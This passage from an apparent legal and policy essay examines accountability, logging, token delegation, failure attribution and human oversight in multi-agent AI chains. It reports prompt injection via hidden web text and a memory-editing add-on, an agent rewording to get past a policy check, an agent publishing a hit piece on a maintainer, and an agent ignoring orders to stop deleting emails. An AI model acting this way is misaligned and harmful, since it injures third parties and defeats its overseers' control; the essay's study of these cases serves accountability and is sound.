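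Regulators could avoid this by setting the fine at £50, but they would need to know the risk. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator doesn't know this. The risk also varies greatly between instructions. "Find me a cheap hotel" is vague but nearly harmless, whereas "get me those prices" could be dangerous if the agent has a list of passwords. A rule about wording would cover both instructions equally, but a rule about which tools agents may use could restrict only the dangerous one.

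Uncertainty about how much detail a court expects makes over-deterrence worse. Some people will write pages of warnings, and others will stop using agents for work they could have delegated safely. Criminal penalties deter people more than fines do, because few would risk prison to save an hour of work. Requiring intention protects ordinary users from this over-deterrence.

Discouraging delegation would do very little harm for some tasks. In Köbis and colleagues' language experiments, 74 per cent of participants who had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves said they would rather do it themselves next time. But the task was to report ten die rolls, which takes a few minutes. If a company stopped using agents to compare thousands of prices, it would have to hire more staff or do without the comparison.

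## What must be recorded, and how an act is traced to a person

Derivative and standalone accountability both hold a person responsible, so both require evidence that identifies that person. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that, according to the Ninth Circuit, a person does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, not the agentic tool. Techdirt described working out which person as the challenging part. In a delegation chain, most of the evidence for this is data that a company chose to keep or delete.

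### What each design has to prove

Suppose the rival in the price-list case notices a strange login to its dealer portal. It has the time of the login, an internet address and a leaked username. Under derivative accountability, it must show which subagent logged in, who gave that subagent its task, and so on up the chain to a human. If its claim depends on authority, it must also show what each party allowed the next one to do. The rival therefore needs an unbroken execution log.

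The main evidence for a standalone claim is the record of the manager's instructions and the agents' permissions, along with any warnings the software displayed and anything that shows what the manager knew or wanted. A prosecutor who charges an attempt may not need records from the middle of the chain. A negligence claim still needs some of them, because the rival has to show that the manager's carelessness caused the login.

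Many companies keep records that would satisfy neither design. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, separates evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether it was adequate. "Policy check passed" is evidence of process. For reconstruction, Solozobov would record the decision's context, logic, connections to other systems, signs of quality, any human override, and timing. Systems that follow fixed rules can fill in five of these six groups almost automatically. In Solozobov's assessment, agent systems can't fully fill in any of them, because several agents and vendors share the decision and each holds part of the evidence. This assessment is one author's analysis of system designs and has not been measured in real systems.

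### A record of the price-list search

The table shows what a good record might contain if the manager typed "public sources only" and the orchestrator left those words out. The times and settings are invented.

| Field | Entry | Derivative accountability | Standalone accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing person | Sales manager, signed in to a company account | Essential | Essential |
| Instruction, word for word | 09:02: "Get the prices our rival charges dealers. Public sources only." | Shows the limits of authority | Essential |
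| Standing rules and their version | Company rules, version 14, with nothing about passwords | Shows the limits of authority | Essential |
| Permissions | Every subagent may read websites and submit forms | Helps to show authority | Essential |
| Warnings and response | "Agents may use login details they find." The manager clicked "Continue". | Rarely needed | Essential for knowledge of the risk |
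| Each handoff, word for word | 09:04, orchestrator to third subagent: "find the current dealer price list and return it as a table" | Essential | Helps to show causation |
| Authority passed at each hop | Same web access as the orchestrator, with no limit on sources | Essential | Helps to show causation |
| Identity of each agent | Model version and the company running it | Essential | Useful if several companies share the blame |
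| Material read before the act | 09:11: copy of the forum page with the password | Helps to explain the act | Helps to show causation |
| The act itself | 09:12: login with the leaked password, then a download | Essential | Needed for a civil claim, but not for an attempt |
| What the manager saw afterwards | A table of prices. The manager opened the log a week later and kept using them. | Essential for ratification | Shows later knowledge |

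The record has no field for the manager's state of mind, because software can't record it. A court has to infer it from the wording of the instructions, the warnings and what the manager did next. A warning in the record proves only that the screen displayed some text and that someone clicked a button. Refused and reworded requests are often better evidence, so the record should include failed attempts as well as the final instruction.

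Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that no log entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agents complied, however many events it lists. For example, if the log omits the text of the handoffs, it can't show whether the orchestrator passed on "public sources only". Neither the rival nor the manager can then show where the authority stopped.

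Nian and colleagues also describe an agent that drafts an email, fails a policy check, changes the wording and gets a human to approve the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an agent that got around the rules looks the same as one that followed them.

### Tokens, credentials and mandates

Software usually proves its permissions with an access token, which a server issues so that a program can use an account without the owner's password. OAuth is the most common system for issuing these tokens. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet technical standards, published a method for exchanging one token for another that suits delegation quite well.

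The orchestrator sends the manager's token and its own to the authorisation server, and receives a new token that names the manager as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor. When the orchestrator hands over a task, the subagent makes a similar exchange. The resulting token still names the manager as the subject, but names the subagent as the current actor, with the orchestrator nested inside as the previous one. Each exchange can narrow the permissions. A service that receives the last token can read the whole chain from it.

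But the standard makes nesting the earlier actors optional, and services must ignore them when deciding whether to allow access. It also permits "impersonation", in which the new token makes it look as though the manager were acting personally. Permissions also tend to be crude. A token can easily express "may read this calendar", but "public sources only" is hard to turn into a setting that a server could check. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, endorse earlier criticism that OAuth is too coarse for short-lived agents.

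In the price-list case, the token wouldn't have helped the rival much, because the subagent got in with a stolen password and had no reason to show the portal its own token. Such a system identifies agents that ask for access properly.

Agents from companies that share no login system need identification that works across companies. Ramil and colleagues use decentralised identifiers, which people can create from a cryptographic key without a central registrar. Whoever holds the matching private key can prove control of the identifier. An issuer can then attach a verifiable credential, a signed statement such as "this agent may spend £500 for Acme until Friday". In their framework, a time-limited credential ties the agent's actions to a responsible human, who can't easily disown them. They also assume that an attacker can register any number of valid identifiers at almost no cost. An identifier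 can therefore be traced to a person only if someone has checked that person's identity.

Payment companies have a similar problem, because a bank needs to know whether the customer agreed to a purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, records this agreement in signed "mandates". If the customer is present, they sign a cart mandate, which lists the exact goods and the price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the customer signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The intent mandate also contains a plain-language description of the purchase, which the agent writes and the customer confirms. This description is valuable evidence because it shows how the agent interpreted the request before it spent anything.

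If Sebastian Heyneman had signed a mandate with a limit of 500 francs, he would have had a clear record that he never authorised a sponsorship costing 24,000 francs. But his agent agreed to the deal by text message, and a payment protocol can block the payment without stopping the agent from promising it. The Davos organisers might also never have seen the mandate.

### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed this exact data and that nobody has changed the data since. If someone signed "public sources only" with the manager's key, the company can't later delete those words without invalidating the signature.

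A signature doesn't prove who used the key. A thief may have copied the key, or an agent with access to the manager's computer may have signed on its own. The signature also doesn't prove that the manager read the text, that the statement is true, or that the agents obeyed it. A subagent can put a valid signature on a false account of its own work. Nian and colleagues similarly criticise delegation tokens for covering the moment of authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards.

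When a company secures its log also matters. Nian and colleagues grade logs from level 0, where anyone can alter an entry unnoticed, to level 3. At level 2, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so a changed entry no longer matches the next. At level 3, digital signatures let outsiders check the log without trusting the company that kept it. A company can raise an old log's level by signing it, which protects the log from then on but can't show whether anyone edited it earlier.

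### How often the whole chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well records connect acts to people. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains the full chain, from the agent that acted back to the person who started it. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chain an investigator can recover, from the acting agent back to the first gap.

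Suppose a chain has six hops and the system correctly records each hop 95 per cent of the time. If the gaps are independent, the probability of a complete chain is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

About 26 per cent of acts can't be traced all the way to a person, even though each hop looks well documented. About 90 per cent of chains are complete with two hops, as in the price-list case, and about 60 per cent with ten. For 95 per cent of six-hop chains to be complete, the system would have to record each hop about 99.1 per cent of the time.

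Real gaps may not be independent. If one faulty program loses the records of all six hops at once, the gaps fall in the same 5 per cent of runs and the other 95 per cent are complete. If no two gaps fall in the same run, only 70 per cent are complete. To find its own figure, a company should test whole chains instead of multiplying the averages for each hop.

In a deep chain, the average number of hops traced can overstate an investigator's success. In the same example, an investigator traces about 5.03 of the six hops on average, but if the gap is at the top, the investigator can identify every agent and still not know who gave the instruction. For derivative accountability, that is little better than having no log. Standalone accountability also depends on tracing the top of the chain, but in a case of attempt it can be established despite several gaps lower down.

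Current tools are best at identifying the agent that carried out an act. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and writes a signed entry in a log. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its records identify the agent that acted but only part of the chain above it. The researchers acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case.

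If the logs are gone, weaker evidence sometimes remains. Another of the group's methods hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent names, accuracy fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. The signal can be evidence of which agent wrote a passage, but not of who authorised it.

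### Finding the agent that went wrong

A complete log may run to hundreds of steps, and somebody has to find the one that caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Agent accuracy is how often a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it identifies the exact mistaken step. Step accuracy is stricter because one agent may act many times.

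The best-known test is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, according to *FALAT* (2026). Human experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method in the original study identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent. A later survey, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), calls the step accuracy "miserable".

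Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2025 methods with three models from 2026. When a model read the whole log at once, it still found the exact step in only 15 to 18 per cent of cases. The paper's own method did much better. It first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how the error spread.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
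|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best method in the 2025 study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2 reading the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | RecordRoute | – | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant, 218 runs | RecordRoute | – | 27.1% |

The highest scores come from artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one controlled error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed. The step that caused each failure is therefore reliably known, but a real failure seldom has a single clear cause. The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in about 91 per cent of the artificial failures and 27 per cent of the natural ones in TraceElephant.

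That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of artificial errors. Runs averaged about six records in Who&When Pro and about 27 in TraceElephant, so TraceElephant had many more wrong answers to choose from. RecordRoute also learns from labelled examples, and it had thousands for Who&When Pro but fewer than 200 for TraceElephant. Still, 27 per cent was the best result among the three trained methods that Duan and colleagues compared in detail on TraceElephant, and real delegation chains can be much longer. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses the LongRCA test, in which runs average 156 steps.

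People find long logs difficult too. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), human annotators marked the critical error in 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two honest expert witnesses could easily give a court different answers about which error was critical.

The question in these tests also differs slightly from the one a court would ask. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the run from failing. Lawyers use a similar "but for" test of causation, but they accept that one harm can have several causes. More importantly, the runs in these tests failed at their tasks, whereas the task in the price-list case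 succeeded, because the manager got the prices. In these tests, the error to be found is also an agent's mistake and the human's instruction is taken as given, though a standalone claim is about that instruction.

Failure attribution helps an investigator decide where to look, but it shouldn't be the only evidence against anyone. It matters little under the rule for employers when all the agents work for one company, but much more when they belong to different companies or when the claim depends on where in the chain the limit on authority disappeared.

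Good records of handoffs help with both tasks. Luo and colleagues trace handoffs and repeated content back from the final result, so that the model reads only the relevant steps. With two of the models they tested, this method was slightly more accurate than the best competing one and used 66 to 90 per cent fewer tokens.

### Instructions planted by outsiders

An agent reads its instructions and its source material as text, so a stranger can hide an order in a web page or document. This is called prompt injection. Suppose the forum page with the leaked password also contained the words "log in here for the current list", in white letters on a white background. In that case, the subagent logged in because of the hidden words, not because of the manager's instruction.

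Under derivative accountability, planted instructions shouldn't widen the subagent's authority, because authority has to come from something the principal said or did. An employer's liability is harder to rule out, since a human employee who believed a stranger's lie would still have been doing the employer's work. Under a standalone rule, the court would ask whether the manager should have expected planted instructions and limited what the subagents could do.

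The log must record where each piece of text came from and include a copy of each page as the subagent saw it. Without the copy, an outsider who planted an instruction there could edit the page afterwards, and the manager would lose the evidence. Copies also protect victims, because a dishonest user could plant an instruction on their own website and then blame a stranger for it.

Planted instructions can last longer than one task. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, they found an add-on that told the agent to change its long-term memory file. A malicious add-on could use the same technique to influence the agent weeks later, when the original text may be gone. A record of that later session alone wouldn't explain what the agent did, so the log should include every change to the agent's memory and who or what made it.

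### The agent nobody claimed

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project required a human who understood any new code. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character, as he described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

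Shambaugh couldn't tell who ran the agent. With a reader's help, he collected its public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. On The Shamblog, he treated this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity shows that software was doing the work, but a person could have sent it a one-line order at any point without leaving a trace on GitHub.

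He then asked the operator to come forward and prove ownership by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test is sensible but has the same limits as a signature, since it shows who controls the account now and doesn't establish who controlled it when the post appeared.

The operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator told Shambaugh that they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

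The agent's personality came from a text file containing instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", along with an invitation to rewrite the file. The operator said they didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had written it while pretending to be an AI. He noted on The Shamblog that nobody outside had any logs beyond GitHub.

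The delegation chain in this case had only one known hop, from the operator to the agent, but attribution completeness was zero until the operator volunteered some information. Nobody has publicly confirmed the operator's identity. A derivative claim mainly lacks the operator's name, since the post is public and the operator had told the agent to blog and answer comments on its own. A court willing to treat the post as a wrong could easily link it to the assigned work.

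A standalone claim needs more evidence. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack looks like a foreseeable result of the instructions. If the agent added them, the operator's fault was not checking the file. A dated earlier version of the file would show which happened. Even without it, some carelessness is clear, because the operator admitted telling the agent not to ask before replying, and left it running for six days after the attack. Yao, who includes the case among four examples, proposes a duty on developers to build in forensic logging and checks on constraints. That duty would have helped here only if the operator had been unable to switch the logging off.

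If nobody comes forward, a victim in the United States can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website to disclose account details. Many courts first require some evidence that the claim is sound, to protect anonymous speech. English courts can make a similar order, named after the 1973 case of *Norwich Pharmacal*. In the case of MJ Rathbun, GitHub might supply an email address, and each model provider might hold part of the conversation. Nian and colleagues list combining such partial records as an unsolved problem. If the operator runs an open model on a home computer, there is no model provider to ask for records.

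Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators, and wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules. Platforms could do this without publishing names, for example by verifying each operator's identity and keeping it sealed unless a court orders disclosure. That would deter ordinary users from abandoning their agents, but it wouldn't do much to stop criminals who use stolen identities.

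### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. Providers must design these systems to record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

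A search for dealer prices isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the sales manager's company to log it. Even for a high-risk system, the Act mostly describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. It doesn't expressly require a record of each handoff or of the person's exact words. A company could probably comply and still be unable to trace an action through six agents.

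The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which sets strict liability rules for defective products, helps claimants get evidence. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

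The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product that lacks legally required logging functions. This presumption gives companies a good reason to log, which strict liability alone may not. But the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems have not begun, so claimants cannot rely on a breach of those duties for most such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

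A further presumption applies to complicated products. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. A person injured by a long chain of agents might well qualify.

All of this applies to claims against manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, not against someone who merely used the product. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have set similar rules for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presume they had been careless if they refused. Without it, a claimant who wants to prove that an instructing person was careless must rely on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

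The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. A claimant under the Product Liability Directive generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the logs may have been deleted before the claim is brought.

### Prompts in court

US courts already treat stored prompts as ordinary evidence. In May 2025, in the copyright case that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

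In *United States v Heppner* (2026), the defendant had used Claude to work on his defence against fraud charges. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the exchanges were not confidential communications with a lawyer, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's terms allowed the company to disclose data. A manager who asks an agent whether using a leaked password is legal, and then tells it to log in, may be creating the best evidence of their own guilty state of mind.

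Deleting that evidence is risky once a lawsuit is likely. Under the US federal rules, if a court finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence to deprive the other side of it, the court can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavorable to that party. But the rule covers only evidence that someone had a duty to preserve and then lost, so it doesn't apply to a company that never kept a log. This is one reason companies may prefer not to keep one.

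### Privacy and self-incrimination

The two designs intrude on privacy in different ways. An execution log contains a lot about other people, such as the names of a rival's staff or the contents of a stranger's web page. An instruction record is shorter but more personal, because it may show what someone was worried about or tempted to do. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and delete it when they no longer need it. Nian and colleagues accept that full audit records can conflict with this principle, and say they have not established which privacy measures would still leave good enough evidence.

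One reasonable compromise is to match the detail of the records to the possible harm. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or deleting a database. A company could keep full records of logins, payments, messages and deletions, but only brief records of the pages its agents read. It would still need to record every handoff, since these records are short and a missing one can make it impossible to trace an act to a person.

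A company can also store a log in encrypted form and give an outside body only its fingerprint. In a dispute, the company discloses the relevant part, and the fingerprint shows that nobody has altered it. This works only if the company keeps the log, because nobody can rebuild the text from a fingerprint.

The privilege against self-incrimination is a limited obstacle to using a person's prompts as evidence. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment prevents the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. It generally doesn't protect the contents of documents they wrote voluntarily, as the Supreme Court held in *Fisher v United States* (1976), though handing over a document can itself count as testimony if it reveals that the document exists or is genuine. A prosecutor can often avoid this problem by getting the prompts from the AI provider with a warrant. Companies can't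 claim the privilege. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) that the right doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant.

A law that made people create the evidence would be harder to defend. In *Marchetti v United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't punish a gambler for failing to register and pay a gambling tax, because registering would have meant admitting to a crime in most states. A general rule that agent software must store instructions would be much easier to defend, since it applies to everyone and nearly all instructions are lawful. But a legislature that wanted better evidence of state of mind might make users explain why they were giving an instruction, or confirm that they understood it could be illegal. Such a rule would come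 closer to forcing a confession, and people who meant harm would lie.

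## What human oversight each design requires

Good records can show who was responsible for a login, but they don't prevent one. The two designs encourage people to prevent it at different points. Under derivative accountability, a company benefits from having someone watch the agents and stop a bad action anywhere in the chain, although monitoring can also create evidence against the company. Under standalone accountability, the company has most reason to review the instruction, permissions and limits before launch, and to respond to warnings afterwards.

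The two designs differ in which kind of oversight they emphasize. Derivative accountability also gives people a reason to set tight permissions, and a court deciding a negligence claim may expect someone to watch agents that do dangerous work.

### A thousand approvals or one instruction

If the company runs 40 subagents and each takes 25 actions, a person who must approve every action faces 1,000 approvals. These would take more than two hours at eight seconds each and almost 17 hours at a minute each, a more realistic pace for checking a login or a payment. A reviewer who checks the job before launch reads one instruction and perhaps five permission grants, for browsing, submitting forms, sending messages, spending money and deleting files.

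The weakness of the shorter review is that the reviewer doesn't know what the agents will come across. Someone who checked the price search in advance wouldn't have known about the leaked password, but they could have noticed that the agents had permission to submit forms, which they didn't need.

Some systems ask a person to approve a plan instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks once about its plan and again about the finished changes. A plan shows how the orchestrator understood the instruction, so the manager might notice that "public sources only" was left out. But it doesn't show what a subagent two levels down will do when its search fails.

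### How well people review agents' actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an AI agent permission. In the experiment, run in August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went too far, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

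| How the participant gave permission | Share of the excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 59.6% |
| Decided only the actions that a model passed on | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 39.6% |

The model in the second group had passed on all seven excessive actions, so it missed nothing. Participants then approved nearly half of them.

People who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. "Never" blocked every action it covered. Standalone accountability rewards decisions made before launch, so a court applying it should give a user much less credit for choosing "ask" than for choosing "never".

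The participants weren't risking their own money or messages, and some may have welcomed the extra help. Of the 34 people who decided every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68 per cent. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the second one was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

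Even so, a 60 per cent success rate is poor protection over 1,000 approvals. If ten of the actions are excessive and the reviewer has an independent 60 per cent chance of blocking each, four get through on average. The chance of blocking all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and a tired reviewer would probably do worse.

Professionals may not be much more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or a file read that exposes a password may leave no trace in it.

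Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The answers are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers.

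Badly designed approval prompts are partly to blame when human review fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain the effects of a command. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit or haste rather than trust.

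Better information can make approval more useful. Tencent's coding assistant explains complicated commands in plain language before users approve them, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line display of changes were less likely to approve several dangerous types of action, though this doesn't prove that the display made them careful.

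### When the reviewer takes the blame

Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a delegation chain "merely to absorb liability". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The person protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

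In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some blame for looking away from the road, but the job was to watch a car that usually drove itself, and few people can stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

Derivative accountability avoids this problem if it follows the rule for employers, because the company is then liable, not the employee who clicked "approve". The problem returns if a statute treats whoever approved an action as the instructing person. The risk is greater under standalone accountability, since each approval looks like a personal decision. A log with 1,000 approvals under one employee's name could make that employee seem fully in control.

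Solozobov points out that records of a human intervention don't show whether the review was substantive or a formality. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how quickly they respond. Neither measure is conclusive, because reviewers should rarely reject the actions of a reliable agent. A company could get better evidence by adding harmless test requests that a reviewer should refuse and counting how many the reviewer catches.

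A fair rule would hold reviewers personally responsible only if they could understand the request, had time to consider it and were free to refuse. If a reviewer had to approve 1,000 requests in an afternoon, whoever designed the job was careless, not the reviewer.

### Limits that need less attention

A limit that software enforces doesn't depend on a reviewer paying attention or an agent following instructions. IMDA therefore prefers blocking a tool to telling an agent not to use it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

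Limits on further delegation keep the chain small enough to supervise. If an orchestrator and every agent below it may each create three subagents, three layers produce 39 subagents (3 + 9 + 27), while one layer produces three. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "meta-permissions", which control what access an agent may give to others. An agent can be good at a task but bad at judging which other agents to trust with it. IMDA goes further and recommends that an agent's authority generally not be transferable at all, with a clear way to request more authority.

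When agents do delegate, permissions should narrow each time, so that a subagent gets only the access its task needs, such as reading websites but not submitting forms. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked, and that agents look for another route when somebody refuses a request. For example, a read-only subagent could still have copied a confidential price list that someone had posted on the forum.

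Spending caps limit the size of a loss. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. In a delegation chain, the cap has to cover all the agents together, because 40 subagents with a limit of £100 each can spend £4,000 between them.

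Human approval is most valuable for irreversible acts, such as payments. Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's guidance, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is practical. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, mostly simple ones such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30 per cent. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. If the 1,000 actions were divided the same way, people would approve 300 and carry out 100 themselves. That is still a lot of work, so a company might also keep backups, which make some deletions reversible.

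Finally, someone must be able to shut down the whole chain, because subagents with valid access tokens can keep running after the orchestrator stops. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel the tokens of every agent in the chain when monitoring software detects something suspicious. IMDA adds that systems should refuse an action by default if the human reviewer is unreachable. In the hypothetical where Alice's agent hacked a cloud company while she was asleep, that rule would have blocked the hack, and Alice would only have missed out on a place in a class.

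### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. At these points, which are fixed in advance by contract, an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens below it, so that none passes up to the user, or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

An AI agent can't pay anyone, so the first option works only if a person or company stands behind it. If an outside vendor runs the orchestrator, the vendor could buy insurance and promise to cover the user's losses. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that whoever accepts a task should put money into escrow before starting, but a £10,000 deposit would leave £40,000 of a £50,000 loss unpaid. If the sales manager's own company runs the orchestrator, the first option achieves nothing, because the company would be insuring itself.

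A contract also doesn't take away the rights of people who never signed it. The rival could still sue the manager's company if the law made it liable, and the company would then have to recover the money from the vendor. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026) notes that contracts are less useful for protecting third parties and customers with little bargaining power.

If the expected loss is £50 per search, as in the earlier negligence example, the vendor would have to charge at least that much for the promise, and few customers would pay it for a price list. The vendor would usually prefer its agent to stop and ask. Firebreaks could then bring back the many approval requests they were meant to avoid, unless contracts use them sparingly, for example where work passes to another company or before an irreversible act.

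The first option is a contractual form of derivative accountability, in which somebody other than the user pays for the agents' wrongs. The second leads back to standalone accountability because the human gives a new instruction. If the third subagent had stopped after finding the password and asked the manager whether to use it, a click on "yes" would have been clear evidence of a wrongful order, and an obedient agent would not have logged in after a "no".

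Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, would divide responsibility along the chain instead of stopping it at one point. Each hop transfers a fraction of the authority to decide, and each party's share of responsibility is the authority it received minus the authority it passed on. If the manager transfers 90 per cent to the orchestrator, which transfers 80 per cent of that to the subagent, the shares are:

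- manager: 1 − 0.9 = 0.10
- orchestrator: 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18
- subagent: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

(Sun gives shares only to the agents and says that they add up to one. That is true only if the party at the top transfers all its authority, so the manager's share here is the remainder.)

An auditor might use these numbers to decide where to look, but they would be a bad basis for compensation. Software that can't pay would bear 90 per cent of the responsibility, and the manager could reduce the remaining 10 per cent by giving the agents even more freedom. Sun has not yet published any experiments with the method.

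### What the EU and Singapore ask for

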